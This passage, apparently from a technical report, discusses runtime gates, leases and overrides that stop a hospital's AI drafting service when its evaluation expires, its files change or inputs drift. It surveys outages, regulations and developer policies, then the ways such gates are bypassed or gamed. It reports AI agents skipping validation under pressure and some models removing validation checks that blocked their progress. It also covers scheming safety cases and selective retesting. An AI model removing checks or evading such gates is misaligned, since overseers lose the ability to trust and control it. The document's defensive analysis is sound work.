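Sigstore's model validation operator uses a webhook, a program that Kubernetes can call before it creates a workload and that may approve, reject or modify the request. The webhook adds a small container that must verify the model's signature before the model server can start. The operator checks only workloads that carry a particular label when Kubernetes creates them, so adding the label to a running server has no effect until Kubernetes creates the workload again.

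The operator can also repeat the check, for example every ten minutes. According to Sigstore's *Model Validation Controller*, a failed repeat check leaves the server running but marks it as not ready. Kubernetes normally then stops sending it new requests, although it would still answer requests that arrive by another route. Repeating the check this way is closer to the hospital's lease than Google Cloud's continuous validation is. Continuous validation only logs violations and may take up to 24 hours to detect them, and its age check is still in preview, according to Google Cloud's *Use the image freshness check*.

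By default, Kubernetes rejects a workload if the webhook does not respond, but Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* recommends that webhooks that modify workloads fail open, with a separate check on the final result. A model gate needs that separate check because, if Sigstore's webhook failed open without one, the model server would start without the verification container. The hospital would need another rule that rejects any model server without that container.

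A webhook that must approve its own restart can lock itself out when the machine it runs on fails, so Sigstore exempts the operator's own workloads. Egan's *How a simple admission webhook lead to a cluster outage* describes how a misconfigured policy webhook brought down a development system shared by many teams. The hosting company SysEleven warns that a failing webhook can overload the Kubernetes control server until attempts to fix the problem time out.

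An administrator could avoid the webhook by starting the model server outside Kubernetes. To prevent this, the hospital could encrypt the weights and have a key server release the key only to a machine whose hardware report shows the approved software. But the key server cannot take the key back, and once the weights are in memory, they stay usable until the model server shuts down. Customers of hosted models cannot demand this protection, because none of the four vendors Ansari examined offers attested inference through its model API.

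Checking the gate on every message gives the fastest reaction, but hashing 140 GB of weights for each reply is impractical, so the check should look up the gate's latest result instead. The hospital could place a proxy, a program that forwards messages, between its patient website and the model server, and set it to forward messages only while the lease is valid. Because the proxy runs on a different machine, an intruder who controls the model server cannot simply ignore an expired lease.

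### The hospital's gate

The gate gives each condition one of three results: pass, fail or unknown.

```
At start-up, and every 15 minutes while the service runs:

  recency   = FAIL     if the evaluation has expired, somebody has
                       revoked it, or an invalidating change is on record
              UNKNOWN  if the time or the records are unavailable
              PASS     otherwise

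  integrity = FAIL     if any digest differs from the manifest
              UNKNOWN  if the gate cannot read a component
              PASS     otherwise

  drift     = FAIL     if any measure has reached its stop threshold
              UNKNOWN  if recent measurements are missing
              PASS     otherwise

  if any result is FAIL:
      end the lease and report the cause
  else if all three are PASS:
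      last_pass = now
      issue a lease for 15 minutes, or until expiry if that is sooner
  else if the service is starting, or now - last_pass >= 1 hour:
      end the lease and report the missing check
  else:
      renew the lease on the same terms and alert the engineer on call
```

An "unknown" result needs its own rule. Treating it as a pass would let anyone who could disconnect the evaluation records disable the recency check, while treating it as a failure would stop the service during every brief network fault. Kubernetes (2022) suggests a compromise in which critical checks fail closed and less critical ones fail open. The hospital's three checks are all critical, so its gate instead accepts an unknown result for up to an hour after the last full pass, but never when a server is starting.

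Only a full pass resets the hour, so an intruder cannot extend it by restoring the connection and cutting it again before the check finishes. The gate should measure the hour with a timer that nobody can set back, because it may be unable to confirm the current time.

### Availability and the length of a lease

Suppose the gate consulted three services for every message, one each for evaluation records, digests and drift measurements, and refused whenever any of them was down. If each service is up 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all three are up 0.999³, or about 99.7%, of the time. The gate would then refuse messages for about 26 hours a year, during which roughly 21,900 would arrive. If it depended on only one such service, it would refuse messages for just under nine hours a year.

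A lease lets the system keep running through short outages. The table compares three rules, assuming that the gate resumes as soon as the missing service recovers. In the middle column, each service's 8.8 hours of annual downtime occur in a single outage.

| Rule | Lost per year, if every outage lasts 30 minutes | Lost per year, if each service fails once | Longest time a server can run after losing contact |
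|---|---|---|---|
| Check on every message | 26 hours | 26 hours | Seconds |
| One hour of tolerance, checks every 15 minutes | None | 24 hours | 1 hour, about 830 drafts |
| Six-hour lease, renewed every 15 minutes | None | 9 hours | 6 hours, about 5,000 drafts |

The six-hour lease helps only if the server renews it early. A ten-minute outage could stop a server that waits until the last few minutes to renew.

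The drawback is that revocation can be delayed. If the clinical safety team withdraws an evaluation, a server that asks for permission only every six hours can keep using it for up to six hours. If the server renews every fifteen minutes, an explicit refusal can end the lease as soon as it arrives, however much time is left. The six-hour delay then occurs only when the refusal can't reach the server, but an intruder can cause this by blocking the connection.

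The hospital's one-hour tolerance has a similar weakness, and it adds to the delay an intruder can cause by replaying an old timestamp file. If that file is valid for an hour, the service could run for two hours after a revocation and produce about 1,670 drafts. That risk seems reasonable if it keeps the service running through most network faults, though a service that can move money or prescribe medicines would probably need a shorter limit.

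### An evaluation that expires at night

The hospital's evaluation is valid through 30 November. The gate renews the lease for the last time at 23:45 that day, and the proxy stops forwarding messages at midnight. The hour of tolerance does not apply, because the gate treats an expired evaluation as a failure, not an unknown result. Yet the evaluation is almost certainly as good a guide a minute after midnight as it was a minute before.

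If messages arrive evenly, about 830 come in each hour. Suppose a clinician starts new tests at 8:00 and grades one answer a minute. Grading the 299 answers takes about five hours, so the service returns at about 13:00, after about 10,800 messages have arrived. If staff need three minutes to write each reply, answering those messages would take about 540 hours, or 68 eight-hour shifts. The group is unlikely to have enough staff available on a Tuesday morning to do this.

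Many patients would wait, including some with urgent symptoms. Whether the stop did more harm than good would depend on how often the drafts were dangerous and how quickly staff could find the urgent messages without them. The hospital could avoid this stop by setting expiry for 10:00 on a working day and finishing the new tests before then.

### The Firefox certificate

Something similar happened to millions of users of Firefox, Mozilla's web browser, in May 2019. Firefox requires Mozilla's signature on add-ons, small programs that extend the browser, because malicious ones were once a serious problem. Nearly all of the more than 15,000 add-ons depended on the same intermediate certificate. Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* explains that the certificate expired early on 4 May GMT, which was Friday evening in California. Firefox could no longer verify the add-ons,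 so it disabled them, although they had not changed. Mooney's *Add-ons Incident Retrospective Summary* estimates that 40% to 50% of Firefox users had add-ons.

Firefox checked each user's add-ons about once every 24 hours, at different times, so the failures spread gradually. This gave Mozilla time to push out a change that suspended the checks. By Mooney's account, it did so about six hours after the expiry. If the checks were evenly spread, a quarter of the users with add-ons had lost them by then. The final share was probably higher, because browsers looked for such changes only every six hours.

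Mozilla began sending out a new certificate after about nine hours, and it took another 6 to 12 hours to reach most users. The main signing key was offline in a secure location, so an engineer had to drive there. Mozilla then needed several attempts to issue the right certificate, each taking an hour or two to test. Mozilla had also switched off the signing system, which it needed to test the repair.

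The repairs continued until 24 May. Mozilla's *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019) reports eight versions of the repair program and six new releases of Firefox, some of which fixed defects in earlier repairs. Testers were hard to reach over the weekend. Some users lost data that their add-ons had stored.

Mozilla knew when the intermediate certificate would expire and had generated a replacement, according to *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* (Saint-Andre and Miller, 2019). The teams that produced the signatures believed that Firefox ignored expiry dates. An earlier change had removed the date check for individual add-ons' certificates but not for the intermediate one, and nobody had tested what would happen when it expired.

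More reminders might have achieved little, because staff did not expect the expiry to stop anything. Saint-Andre and Miller recommend running test machines with their clocks set ahead. The hospital could do the same with a copy of its gate, setting the date to 1 December and checking that the service stops, that the right people get a message, and that a new evaluation restores the service.

The Firefox case shows that a date check that fails closed can disable working software on a large scale, and that restoring the software can take much longer than issuing a new certificate. The comparison with safety evaluations is limited, because a signing certificate contains no information about how an add-on behaves, while a safety evaluation can go out of date in ways that matter. Mozilla also didn't measure how much the outage harmed its users.

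### Stops that spread and stops that attackers provoke

The hospital's gate can stop one service, but a gate run by a model provider could cut off thousands of customers at once. Google had an outage of this kind on 12 June 2025 in Service Control, a system that authorises API requests and enforces usage quotas. In Google's account, quoted by Willison (2025), a new policy with blank fields reached every region within seconds. Service Control could not handle the blanks and crashed repeatedly around the world. Google had introduced the faulty code region by region, but no policy had triggered it during that rollout.

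Google's cloud outage lasted up to seven hours, according to Cyber Security News' *Google Massive Cloud Outage Linked to API Management System*. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports that it affected companies including OpenAI and Shopify. In its incident report, reproduced by its customer Ventrata, Google promises to isolate Service Control's functions and make them fail open.

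Failing open is sensible for quotas, since the worst result is usually that some customers use too much. It is riskier for safety checks, because the gate would stop protecting users whenever it broke. A provider could instead treat a malformed record as "unknown" and introduce new rules on a few servers first. Revocations are harder to stagger, since an urgent one has to reach every server quickly. A simple, fixed format, tested regularly, would make a revocation less likely to crash the gate.

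An attacker may also want the service to stop. The hospital receives about 20 messages a day that describe an overdose and could set an alert at 40. If reaching 40 stopped the service, anyone with a patient account could halt it by sending about 20 false messages. A count this small should only alert staff, who can read the messages and recognise a prank. For thresholds that do stop the service, the hospital could count each patient once a day, so an attacker would need many accounts.

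Attackers could also overload the server that holds the evaluation records. Under the hospital's rule they would have to keep it down for at least 45 minutes, which gives the engineer on call some time to respond. They might provoke a stop to push the hospital onto a weaker fallback system.

### Warnings, restricted service and fallbacks

The hospital should run the gate in a report-only mode for a few weeks before letting it refuse anything. Google Cloud's dry run mode for containers, for example, allows every deployment and logs those that break the rules. From the reports, staff could see how often the gate would have stopped the service and correct bad thresholds before they cause harm.

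Expiry is the easiest refusal to prepare for, because everyone can know the date. The hospital already plans a review on 31 October. It could warn the testing team then, the head of the service two weeks before expiry, and the clinics three days before, so they can arrange extra staff. Each warning should state plainly that the service will stop, since Mozilla's staff had not expected that.

A restricted service could reduce the work left for staff. Half of the messages in the hospital's baseline concern appointments. If the model answered only those, staff would write about 10,000 replies a day instead of 20,000. But a patient may mention chest pain while asking to move an appointment, and the program that sorts the messages could miss it, so the hospital would have to evaluate the restricted service, including the sorting program, before relying on it. Restriction is also a poor response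 to a mismatched digest, because an altered system may be unsafe even for simple requests.

Cesarano and Monperrus argue that AI systems cannot be reliably restored to a known working combination. An adapter fits one base model, a retrieval index depends on the model that computed its embeddings, and a prompt may be written for a particular output format. No standard tool records all of these dependencies. Restoring last year's model while keeping the current adapter and prompt could produce a system that nobody has tested.

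The fallback therefore has to be a complete configured system, with its own manifest and a current evaluation. The hospital should evaluate it on a different date from the main system, or both evaluations will expire on the same night. The hospital should also occasionally send the fallback real messages, with staff checking the drafts, to confirm that it still works. Even then, the fallback will not help with every kind of refusal. If drift stopped the main system, the fallback would receive the same unfamiliar messages.

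The simplest fallback does not use a model. The hospital could send every patient a fixed reply with the emergency number, a notice that answers are delayed and the time to expect one. It could also put messages containing words such as "chest pain" or "overdose" at the front of the staff's queue. A word list will miss many urgent messages, so staff still have to read the rest.

The responses below are judgements about what the hospital might reasonably try first. The fixed reply would go out in every case until drafting resumes.

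| Reason for refusal | First response |
|---|---|
| Evaluation expired, other checks passed | Switch to the fallback, or override for a few hours while new tests run |
| Evaluation revoked | Switch to the fallback, unless the same fault affected its evaluation |
| Digest does not match | Investigate, and restore the evaluated files |
| Drift reached its stop threshold | Staff write replies and grade a sample of recent drafts |
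| Result unknown for an hour | Repair the connection, and let staff write replies meanwhile |

### Overrides

Sometimes the gate will be wrong, or stopping the service will be more dangerous than continuing. The hospital therefore needs an override that staff can use quickly but not routinely.

Google Cloud already provides an override for containers. An operator adds a label to the workload, and the system deploys it even if the policy forbids it. According to Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)*, the system logs every use, even when the container would have passed anyway, and an operator can set the log entry to trigger an alert. Google's continuous validation can then keep reporting the workload as long as it breaks the rules, which makes an old exception harder to forget. The procedure itself doesn't require a second approver or set a time limit.

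A hospital should have both. For the expiry at midnight, its override might read:

```
Override:      expired evaluation only
Manifest:      7d3f...
Reason:        no staff available overnight; new tests begin at 8:00
Requested by:  engineer on call
Approved by:   clinician on call
Valid:         1 December, 00:20 to 14:00
```

The gate would accept this record only with both signatures. Because the override names the manifest and the failed condition, it would not apply to a changed prompt or a new drift alarm that night. It would expire automatically at 14:00, an hour after the tests should finish. To extend it, two people would have to sign again, preferably including someone more senior than the first two.

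An expired evaluation is the easiest failure to override, because nothing else suggests that the system has become unsafe. A mismatched digest calls for more caution, since the engineer may not know what changed. If the safety team has revoked an evaluation because the drafts were dangerous, the people on call at night should not be able to override the refusal.

Overrides also have to work during the emergencies they are meant for. If the second approver's signing key is locked in an office, someone will have to drive there to get it, as happened at Mozilla. If the override program depends on the records server, it will fail along with the checks. Google had this problem during its outage, when it could not post its first public report for about an hour because the status page was also down. The hospital should keep a tested way to sign and deliver an override that does not depend on the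 network or servers the gate normally uses.

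## What laws and company policies require

The hospital group chose its own age limit, drift thresholds and override rules, but a law or company policy could set some of these. As of October 2026, no major AI law or company safety framework appears to require a service to stop automatically when its evaluation is too old or its files have changed. Several call for new tests or reports after a large change, and some set intervals for them. If a company misses a test or report, the usual result is a fine, an inquiry or a decision by its own managers.

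### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect the same day. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers.

Both laws cover frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The hospital's model is almost certainly too small to be covered. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token of training text, a model with 70 billion parameters would need about 240 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and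 Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's law does not treat companies that only use or host other developers' models as frontier developers.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) have nearly the same rule on new assessments. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Neither law defines "substantially modified". Each large developer explains in its safety framework how it decides, so in effect it chooses which modifications require a new summary. It must review the framework every year, but it can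 do so without retesting any model.

A shorter interval applies to models that developers use internally. Every three months, or on another schedule they arrange, large developers must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from that use. A developer that made no assessment in a quarter would seem to have nothing to send.

Protection against tampering is also narrow. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised changes, but the laws do not require this for models already in service. Developers must report an unauthorised change to any frontier model's weights only if it leads to death or injury. An edit to a system prompt, like the one that altered Grok in May 2025, is not a change to the weights. Neither law requires developers to monitor requests or answers for drift.

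Illinois and New York both bar large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without an up-to-date disclosure statement. Developers must renew it every year in Illinois and every two years in New York (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). The statement required in Illinois lists the company's names, offices, owners and contacts, but no test results. Relying on a two-year-old evaluation would therefore not break the law, although failing to report a new address could.

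Even a missing statement would not shut off any AI system. Illinois can impose a fine of $1,000 a day after a hearing. A year's delay would cost the smallest company covered $365,000, less than 0.1% of its revenue.

From 2028, Illinois will also require a yearly audit by an outside party with no financial interest in the developer. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including the requirement to follow its own framework, but does not necessarily retest the models. A developer that breaks a promise in its framework can be fined up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations. If a developer promised to repeat its evaluations every 90 days, missing a date could therefore break the law. This makes such promises more credible but also gives developers a reason not to make them. A 2026 bill from the New York State Senate lists the same maximum fines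 for failing to publish or send a required document.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models. High-risk systems include some medical devices and systems that triage emergency patients. The hospital's service might count as high-risk if it decided which patients needed urgent care.

Once the high-risk rules apply, a substantial modification will require a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. Replacing the hospital's model could qualify, but a winter rise in influenza could not, because nobody has modified the system.

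The Act deals with that kind of change through post-market monitoring, which requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance for as long as it is in use. This could include drift measures, but the Act sets no thresholds for them. The Act also requires protection against tampering with models and their training data. If a provider has reason to think its system no longer complies, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, but this depends on someone at the company first concluding that the system may not comply.

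Some approvals under the Act expire. When an outside body assesses a high-risk system, the certificate it issues lasts at most four or five years, depending on the type of system, and the body can suspend it earlier. Many providers may assess their own systems instead, and those systems receive no such certificate.

The EU has a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will assume that a company that follows the Code complies with the EU AI Act. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (European Commission, 2025) describes evaluation as integral to a model's entire lifecycle. The chapter applies to providers of models that could cause harm on a very large scale and does not cover AI systems built on those models.

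The Code has the clearest re-evaluation rule of these laws and policies. A company must update its safety report on a model if it has reason to believe that its justification for releasing the model no longer holds, for example after further training or the addition of new tools. If the company plans such a change, it must finish the update before the change reaches users. It must also send the EU's AI Office a new report on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions that include one for models that have not changed. That exception weakens the rule as a limit on how old a report can be, because it applies even when things outside the model have changed.

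Small changes around a model can also go unnoticed. *Silent Updates* notes that the Commission's guidelines use computing power as an indicator of substantial modification. This indicator works for further training, but changing a prompt, a filter or the routing of requests may need no training. The paper finds that current obligations apply mostly to the model, although many later changes happen elsewhere in the system.

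Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). After a serious incident, companies that sign the Code must report it within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. They must then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

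### Medical devices and banks

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to a medical device in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, what result counts as a pass, and what the risks are. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

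For example, the maker of a sepsis alarm might plan to retrain it on data from each hospital's patients and install the new version only if it still detects at least 85% of cases in a fixed test. If a retrained version detects only 80%, the maker should not install it. A change outside the plan, such as using the alarm for children, would generally need a new application.

The plan therefore works much like a gate for updates. But if a new version fails, the old one stays in use, however long ago the manufacturer tested it. A drop in accuracy caused by new kinds of patients would not trigger this check unless the manufacturer also monitored the device in use. It is unclear whether the hospital's drafting service would count as a medical device.

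American banks face fewer requirements. The model-risk guidance of April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI, as Srivastava reported and the bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal bank regulator, confirms. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says this is because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance discusses validation and monitoring for other models, but it sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize banks for departing from it.

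A bank may still need controls on its chatbot. According to *SR 26-2 lands*, a post by the software vendor Roval AI, the footnote that excludes generative AI also says that a bank's own risk practices should guide the controls for such tools. The bank would decide how often to evaluate the chatbot. The OCC bulletin promises only a request for information on banks' use of AI.

### What developers have promised

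Six of the nine providers in *Silent Updates* document substantial re-evaluation when they release a major new model. Some companies have also published rules about when to repeat their tests, though these rules change often.

Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, called for new tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also accounts for better methods. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it finished one set of tests three days late. It judged that the delay posed minimal risk, and its revised policy lengthened the interval to six months. A gate with a three-month limit would have blocked the model on the first of those three days. Anthropic's decision may well have been sensible, since three days are unlikely to matter much, but it shows that a company can change a deadline it set for itself.

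Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company dropped its pledge to pause development when safeguards are inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The decision to stop therefore depends partly on what other companies are doing, whereas the conditions in the hospital's gate concern only the hospital's own system and patients.

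The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework relies on triggers and sets no fixed interval. One trigger is a significant change in a model's deployment that makes earlier reports on its abilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applicable. An internal safety group makes recommendations, and the company's leaders decide.

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed making safety cases a condition for continuing training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The proposal is closer to a gate, because a run could not continue without an acceptable case. But the condition applies to training, so it would not by itself stop a model already in use.

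OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. People at the company made this decision before the model was deployed, so there was no running system for a runtime gate to stop.

### How long a safety case stays valid

In a published safety case, Google DeepMind argues that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The company argues that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and enough awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. According to the company's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have both.

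*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers assessed that safety case, each spending about one day a week on it for three months. They recommend that reviewers ask how long a safety case is valid and why. A case based on inability is especially likely to go out of date, because some of the missing abilities are commercially useful. For example, a model that understands its situation better may be a better assistant, so the developer is working to remove the weakness the case relies on. The reviewers therefore want each case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

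In the model card it published with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind says it sets an alert threshold below each dangerous level of ability. If a model stays below the threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular test will also stay below the dangerous level.

Whether this is safe depends on how fast the models improve. Suppose the dangerous level is a score of 80, the alert threshold is 60, and a model scores 55. If development adds five points a month, a successor would score 70 after three months and 85 after six. A three-month interval would therefore be short enough, but six months would be too long. With a sudden jump, a model could reach 80 within either interval.

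The hospital's gate avoids this risk, because it does not extend one model's result to another.

The reviewers also doubt the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million, without any concealment, after a faulty software deployment sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. If the premise is wrong, the case was never sound, and a shorter validity period would not help.

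The review does not propose a validity period of its own. The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind and could not tell whether the company used the case to decide on deployment or wrote it as exploratory research. They also could not tell whether it covered only the model or also its tools, memory and safeguards. Without that information, a gate could not determine which system the case applied to, even if the case had an expiry date.

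### A certificate for each deployment

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a signed certificate that permits a particular AI system to operate for a stated purpose in a stated jurisdiction. An assessor scores the system from 0 to 100 on five dimensions, which are risk, alignment with intended goals, effects on third parties, human control, and auditability. The system qualifies for the certificate only if every score meets its threshold.

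Suppose a regulator set all five thresholds at 80 and the hospital's service scored 92, 88, 85, 90 and 74. The average is almost 86, but the service would fail because 74 is below the threshold. For uses that affect human safety, the lower end of each score's confidence interval must also meet the threshold, so a score of 82 with a margin of error of four points would fail.

The certificate would contain an expiry date, any conditions on use, and a digest of the evidence behind the decision. The issuer could revoke it if a serious incident occurred, the evidence turned out to be false, the system changed beyond its approved scope, or the regulator raised the thresholds. The hospital's gate could easily check the certificate at each renewal.

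The scoring rule needs correcting first. Saparning defines the risk score as the expected probability and severity of harm but approves systems whose score is high enough, which, read literally, would favour the most dangerous systems. The score for effects on third parties has the same problem. Presumably a higher score is supposed to mean a safer system, but the definitions would have to state this before anyone could build the rule into software.

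Saparning also claims that insurance would make the certificates "self-enforcing", because insurers would refuse to cover systems without a valid certificate and operators would then have a strong financial reason to get one. This is plausible where operators need insurance, but some might insure themselves or accept the risk. Losing cover also does not stop a server. Lacking a valid certificate would stop the hospital's service only if a gate checked for one and refused to renew the lease.

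The paper reports no pilot, so there is no evidence yet that insurers would demand these certificates or that different assessors would give the same system similar scores. Under its plan, insurers would adopt the certificates in 2026 and 2027, before regulators write them into law.

The scheme also depends on trustworthy issuers. If an auditor invents results and signs them, every digest will still match, although Saparning argues that digests would expose fake audits. Saparning also expects certification to become indispensable and profitable, which would give issuers a financial interest in approving systems. Independent accreditation and repeated tests by other assessors might reduce this problem, at some cost.

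In the table, the entries for company policies refer to the versions described above.

| Rule | Trigger for new tests or reports | Fixed interval | Consequence of failing or missing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Substantial modification | Four or five years at most, if an outside body issues a certificate | Provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system |
| EU Code of Practice | Reason to doubt the justification for release | Six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Commission can request information or order a recall |
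| FDA change control plan | Change outside the plan | None | New application before the change |
| Illinois law | New or substantially modified frontier model | One year for framework review and, from 2028, audit; three months for internal-use summaries, by default | Fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| New York law | New or substantially modified frontier model | One year for framework review; three months for internal-use summaries, by default | Fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
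| US banking guidance, April 2026 | None for generative AI | None | None |
| Anthropic, October 2024 policy (replaced in 2026) | Fourfold increase in effective compute | Six months | Company decides |
| OpenAI, April 2025 framework | Earlier reports no longer apply | None | Company's leaders decide |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro model card | Next regular test | Regular, length not given | Company decides |
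| Saparning's certificate (proposal) | Incident, false evidence, change beyond scope or new thresholds | Expiry date on each certificate | Loss of permission and possibly of insurance |

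## How gates are bypassed and how a pass can mislead

Even if a law required the hospital group to run a gate, the group would still decide which services the gate covers, who can override it and what counts as a pass. Any of these decisions can let an unsafe system keep running. A gate that nobody has bypassed can also pass an unsafe system, because the test inputs may not resemble what patients write.

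### Services outside the gate

The hospital's proxy can stop only the messages that pass through it. If another team writes a nightly job that drafts 3,000 appointment reminders and sends its requests straight to the model server, the job will keep running even while the gate is blocking every patient's message. Requests to a copy of the model on a researcher's computer, or to an outside host under a second contract, would also bypass the gate.

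People usually have a reason for such exceptions. When Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests in 2026, they were running without their usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that this was intentional, for the evaluation. The harm therefore came from an exempted use rather than the public service, although the models were exempt from safeguards inside the system, not from a gate.

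The hospital can find some uses the gate does not cover by comparing the number of requests the model server processed with the number the proxy forwarded. If the server processed 23,000 requests in a day and the proxy forwarded 20,000, the other 3,000 came by another route. The hospital could then set the server to reject requests that do not come from the proxy. Finding copies on other machines is harder and would require a record of who has downloaded the weights.

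### Overrides, thresholds and baselines

If the gate stops the service 90 times a year and only two of the stops have a real cause, a clinician who approves every override without reading it will be right 98% of the time. The clinician will have no reason from experience to look harder, but twice a year an unsafe system will go back into service. Requiring a second signature helps little if both people have learned to approve without reading.

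The best remedy is to reduce the number of false stops. The hospital can also review each override on the next working day and record whether the refusal was correct. A check gives no protection if everyone overrides it, so the hospital should repair or remove any condition that staff override three times in a few months.

Deadlines can weaken an evaluation. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release. SecureBio got four and reduced the scope of its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. A gate that checked only for a recent, signed evaluation would accept the shortened one, so its rule should also list the tests the evaluation must contain.

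AI agents that maintain software may give in to the same pressure. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), agents built and improved other AI agents while a simulated business user pressed them to cut corners. The agents mostly held firm against open disagreement, but they gave in every time the user pushed them to skip validation. The sample is small, with only 24 scorable instances of pressure across seven tasks. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that, in the company's own audits, some models removed validation checks that were blocking their progress. If the hospital lets an AI agent maintain its service, it should keep the gate's code and settings where the agent cannot edit them.

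After a drift alarm, an engineer could silence the monitor by making last week's messages the new baseline, unless the signed evaluation statement contains the old baseline's digest. The hospital could also put its thresholds in the statement. It might apply stricter thresholds immediately but delay looser ones by a week, so that nobody could loosen a limit on Thursday to get a release through on Friday. If a threshold were clearly wrong, staff could use a short-lived override during the delay.

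### Repeating a test until it passes

Suppose a system has a 20% chance of passing any one run of a test. If the operator runs the test ten times and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one pass is

$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^{10} \approx 0.89$$

An operator who keeps only the best result will therefore probably have a genuine pass to sign. The hospital's test allows no failures in 299 emergency messages, so it is harder to beat this way, but retries still weaken it. The figures below assume that every run uses new messages.

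| System's true failure rate | Chance of passing one run | Chance of at least one pass in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 22% | 92% |
| 1% | 5% | 40% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 2% |

The hospital wants to rule out failure rates of 1% or more. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1% passes one run in twenty, but it has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. A complete record of the ten runs would contain about 30 failures in 2,990 messages, while the signed statement, covering only the passing run, would correctly list 0 failures in 299.

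Someone can retest a system until it passes without meaning to bypass the gate. A technician might reword the prompt after each failed run and test again, believing the new wording is better. If the rewording makes no difference, the chance of an eventual pass is the same as if the technician had rerun the original prompt each time.

Logging every run would expose unreported runs. If the gate issues the random number that selects the messages for each run, it can also count the runs. If it issues ten numbers and receives only one result, nine runs are missing. The evaluator may have good explanations, such as a grading program that crashed, but should record them before anyone sees the scores.

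The hospital should also fix the pass rule in advance, including how many attempts it allows. If it allowed ten attempts, each run would need 525 messages instead of 299, again with no failures, to keep the overall chance of passing at 5% for a system at the 1% limit.

Incomplete records can also prevent honest researchers from reproducing their own results. *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (2026), which sets out its evaluation rules before the main experiment, discloses that its authors cannot reproduce their own published figure of 57% from the records they kept. They reported this instead of replacing the number.

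Tests for dangerous abilities are more likely to detect an ability if the model gets several tries. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* quotes an earlier Anthropic rule that counted a model as able to do a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries. Under that rule, a model with a 20% chance of success per try would count as capable 89% of the time. The hospital could similarly send each test message ten times and fail the system if any draft is dangerous.

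### Who signs the evaluation

If the head of the drafting service also holds the evaluator's signing key, one person can choose the tests, discard bad runs and approve the result. The hospital gives the key to its clinical safety team, which should not report to the head of the drafting service. Two hospital groups could also test each other's services.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announces that the company has started giving a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally.

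Complete independence is hard for evaluators to achieve. NPR reports that Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, has a separate business relationship to promote Anthropic's products. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its free use of their products and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal requirements would change this.

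### What zero failures can show

Suppose an honest, independent evaluator sends the hospital's system 1,000 messages and finds no harmful drafts. By the same formula that gave 1 in 100 for 299 messages, the evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. At 20,000 messages a day, that still allows up to about 60 harmful drafts a day. To lower the limit to one a day, the evaluator would need about 60,000 messages without a failure, or three days of the hospital's traffic.

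Even the 0.3% depends on assumptions that often fail. The table shows how much two common problems would raise it.

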